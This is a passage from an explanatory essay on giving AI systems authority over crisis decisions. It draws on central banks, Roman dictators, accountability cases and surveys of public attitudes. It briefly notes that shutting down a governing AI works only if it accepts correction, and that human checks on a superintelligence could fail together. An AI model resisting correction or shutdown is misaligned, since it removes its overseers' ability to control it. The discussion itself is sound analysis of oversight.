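|---|---|---|---|
| What voters can check | Inflation, every month | Infections and deaths, though people weigh them differently against lost freedom | Handling of false alarms, but not of real attacks |
| Chances to learn from mistakes | Several decisions a year | A few outbreaks in a decade | Perhaps none |
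| Reversing a mistake | Change rates at the next meeting | Reopen the borders within days | Impossible after a launch |
| Who sets the aim | Government or legislature | Government or legislature, by stating what level of risk is too high | Government or legislature, probably in secret |

The analogy supports an AI with a narrow task, a published aim and decisions that officials can reverse. For instance, a parliament could let such an AI impose travel restrictions for two weeks at a time and vote on each renewal. The analogy gives much less support to an AI that could launch missiles.

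Rost also argues that the checks on an AI far beyond its overseers' understanding would tend to fail together, since each requires somebody to judge its work. A central bank may explain itself badly and still have to answer a legislator's questions, and the government can replace its governor if the answers are poor. Suppose that each of three such checks misses a bad decision 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. If they tend to fail together, that chance could approach 20%. Rost is describing a superintelligence. Experts can still judge much of what present models do, so the argument counts less against using those models.

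Authorisation can also go out of date. Lazar compares it to consent, which people must be able to withdraw. Developers may replace a model within months, so voters could soon be governed by one they never authorised. When a central bank changes governor, the government appoints the successor, whereas a developer trains the next model. The law would have to require each new model to be examined and approved, as a new governor would be.

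Human authority over nuclear launches is even less like a central bank's. An American president has no published goal to meet and needs nobody's consent to launch, but does face an election and a fixed term. The Romans also used a time limit to constrain the dictators they appointed in emergencies, who served for six months at most. By tradition, Cincinnatus won his war and resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC. Rost attributes the institution's success partly to dictators having to go on living among Romans who expected them to step down. An AI would not face that social pressure, so its term would depend on people being able to switch it off.

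### Who answers for a mistake

Accountability has several parts, and neither leaders nor AI systems have all of them. Rost follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in dividing it into being open about decisions, having to justify them to somebody, and facing consequences. For a crisis decision, it helps to split the consequences further into punishment, removal and compensation.

| | A leader | An AI | Who could answer in its place |
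|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning | An inquiry can demand papers and testimony | Investigators can read logs and repeat the decision | Engineers, and the officials who chose it |
| Punishment | Possible but rare | Nothing it can clearly be made to suffer | Officials or executives who were negligent |
| Removal | Election, dismissal or impeachment | Shutdown, if it accepts correction | The minister who kept it in service |
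| Compensation | The state usually pays | It owns nothing | The developer, its insurer or the state |

Leaders are less accountable in practice than in theory. A British inquiry into the Iraq War lasted seven years, questioned Tony Blair twice and criticised his decisions, but he had left office before it began and no court tried him. The US navy punished none of the USS Vincennes's crew for shooting down the Iranian airliner, though the American government agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. Some leaders are punished. Leopoldo Galtieri, the head of Argentina's military government, lost power within days of losing the Falklands War in June 1982. A military court later sentenced him to twelve years in prison for his conduct of the war, but he was pardoned in 1989.

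Expecting punishment can improve a leader's decisions, but it can also make them worse. Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that a leader who expects prison or death after a modest defeat has a reason to keep fighting in the hope of winning. An AI with no fear of prison would not prolong a war for that reason, but the threat of prison would not stop it from starting one either.

Removal is the easiest way to hold an AI accountable. A government can switch off a program in minutes, whereas the US Senate has never removed a president by impeachment. But switching off the program helps little if the developer supplies a replacement with the same fault. Suing the AI would not help either, because software usually has no legal capacity of its own. Albania's Constitutional Court found this to be true of Diella, the country's AI minister.

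People can answer for what software does, as they did after Robodebt, when the Australian government agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation and a royal commission questioned the ministers and officials responsible. With a model, the people responsible can more easily blame one another. The official can say he followed the system everyone told him was better, and the developer can say the government used it for something it was not built for. Lazar therefore wants every explanation to state which people caused the decision and how. A law could go further and assign liability beforehand, to the developer for faults it concealed, to the agency for using a model outside its tested limits, and to a named minister for putting it into service.

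A law that assigns liability for an AI's decisions would have to blame people in proportion to the control they had. If an officer has sixty seconds to overrule a system that is nearly always right, punishing him when it errs mostly shields the people who designed his job. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in his position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The law would also be limited in what compensation it could secure. COVID-19 did far more damage than any developer could pay for, so the public would bear most of the cost of a bad pandemic decision, whoever made it, and after a full nuclear war there might be no court left to hear a claim.

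### What the public thinks

If authority depends on authorisation, it matters whether people would give it. IE University in Spain has surveyed Europeans about technology every year since 2019. *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019) describes its first survey, which covered eight countries and produced the one-in-four figure quoted earlier. In its 2021 survey, 51% of Europeans supported giving parliamentary seats to algorithms. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) adds that majorities opposed the idea in Britain (69%), the Netherlands (56%) and Germany (54%).

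The survey question was milder than most headlines about it. Pérez-Ortiz writes in *Will AI replace policymakers?* that it proposed reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm that would use the respondent's own data to maximise the respondent's interests. Some people may have pictured an unusually loyal representative sitting among human ones, which is very different from an AI ruling alone. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) reports that hardly anyone wanted a flawless AI boss when the university's researchers asked about one in October 2025.

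The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues cover more countries. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* describes the fourth round, which the project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* dates to May 2025. The project's yearly review, *Democracy and AI*, says that 58% think AI could make better decisions than local representatives. That figure is probably a mistake, because the project's other publications give 37% or 38% for this question and 58% for trust in chatbots. For 2026, The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports a Quinnipiac University telephone poll of American adults.

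| Survey | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IE University, published 2021 | 2,769 people in 11 countries | Give some parliamentary seats to an algorithm? | 51% of Europeans in favour |
| IE University, October 2025 | 3,010 adults in 10 countries | A human boss who sometimes errs, or a flawless AI boss? | 90.3% chose the human |
| Global Dialogues, May 2025 | About 1,050 people in 68 countries | Could AI make better decisions for you than government representatives? | 38% agreed |
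| Global Dialogues, May 2025 | The same people | Who do you trust to act in your best interests? | 58% their chatbot, 28% elected officials |
| Global Dialogues, ninth round | 1,103 people in 69 countries | If AI decided more accurately than people, should it ever set the rules everyone lives under? | 65.8% said never |
| Quinnipiac, 2026 | 1,397 American adults | How often can you trust information from AI? | 21% said most of the time or almost always |

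These answers look contradictory mainly because they concern different things. When people say whether an AI could decide better, they are predicting its ability, and many are comparing it with politicians they distrust. Whether it should set the rules depends on whether it has the right to. In the ninth round, far more people thought AI could make better decisions than wanted it to decide for them. Respondents seem to distinguish expertise from authority, as Estlund does.

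Only 8.4% of respondents wanted a human to decide on their behalf, according to the Collective Intelligence Project, so most people rejected both AI and human representatives. In every demographic group, at least 45% agreed that people should make the decision because it affects them and not the AI. However, the questions were about community decisions, which people can realistically take part in themselves, unlike the response to a missile alarm.

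People in the Global Dialogues trusted the chatbots they used far more than the companies that produce them. In the Quinnipiac poll, only 5% of Americans thought the organisations developing AI represented their interests. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports similar distrust of technology executives on both sides of the Atlantic. A person can find a chatbot helpful with a tax form and still not want the company behind it to influence decisions about war.

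Many people want a human involved even when that might make the decision less accurate. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% of the Americans surveyed preferred an AI and a doctor together for medical scans, even if the AI had proved more accurate, and 3% would rely on the AI alone. Those who preferred both may expect the pair to do better than either alone, but the experiments on AI advice suggest that this is often wrong when the AI is more accurate than the human.

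Whether voters would trust anyone to supervise a governing AI depends heavily on where they live. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 13,696 adults in 12 countries between February and May. About eight in ten people in Pakistan and Bangladesh trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, but about four in ten or fewer did in Chile, Colombia and Peru.

None of these questions mentioned a war or a missile alarm, and opinions could change quickly after a disaster caused by a leader or by an AI. How much the public's reluctance should count depends on which theory of authority one accepts. In Lazar's view, an AI that voters had refused to authorise would have no right to govern them, even if they badly underestimated it. In Raz's view, their refusal would matter mainly as a sign that they could not yet tell how good its judgement was.
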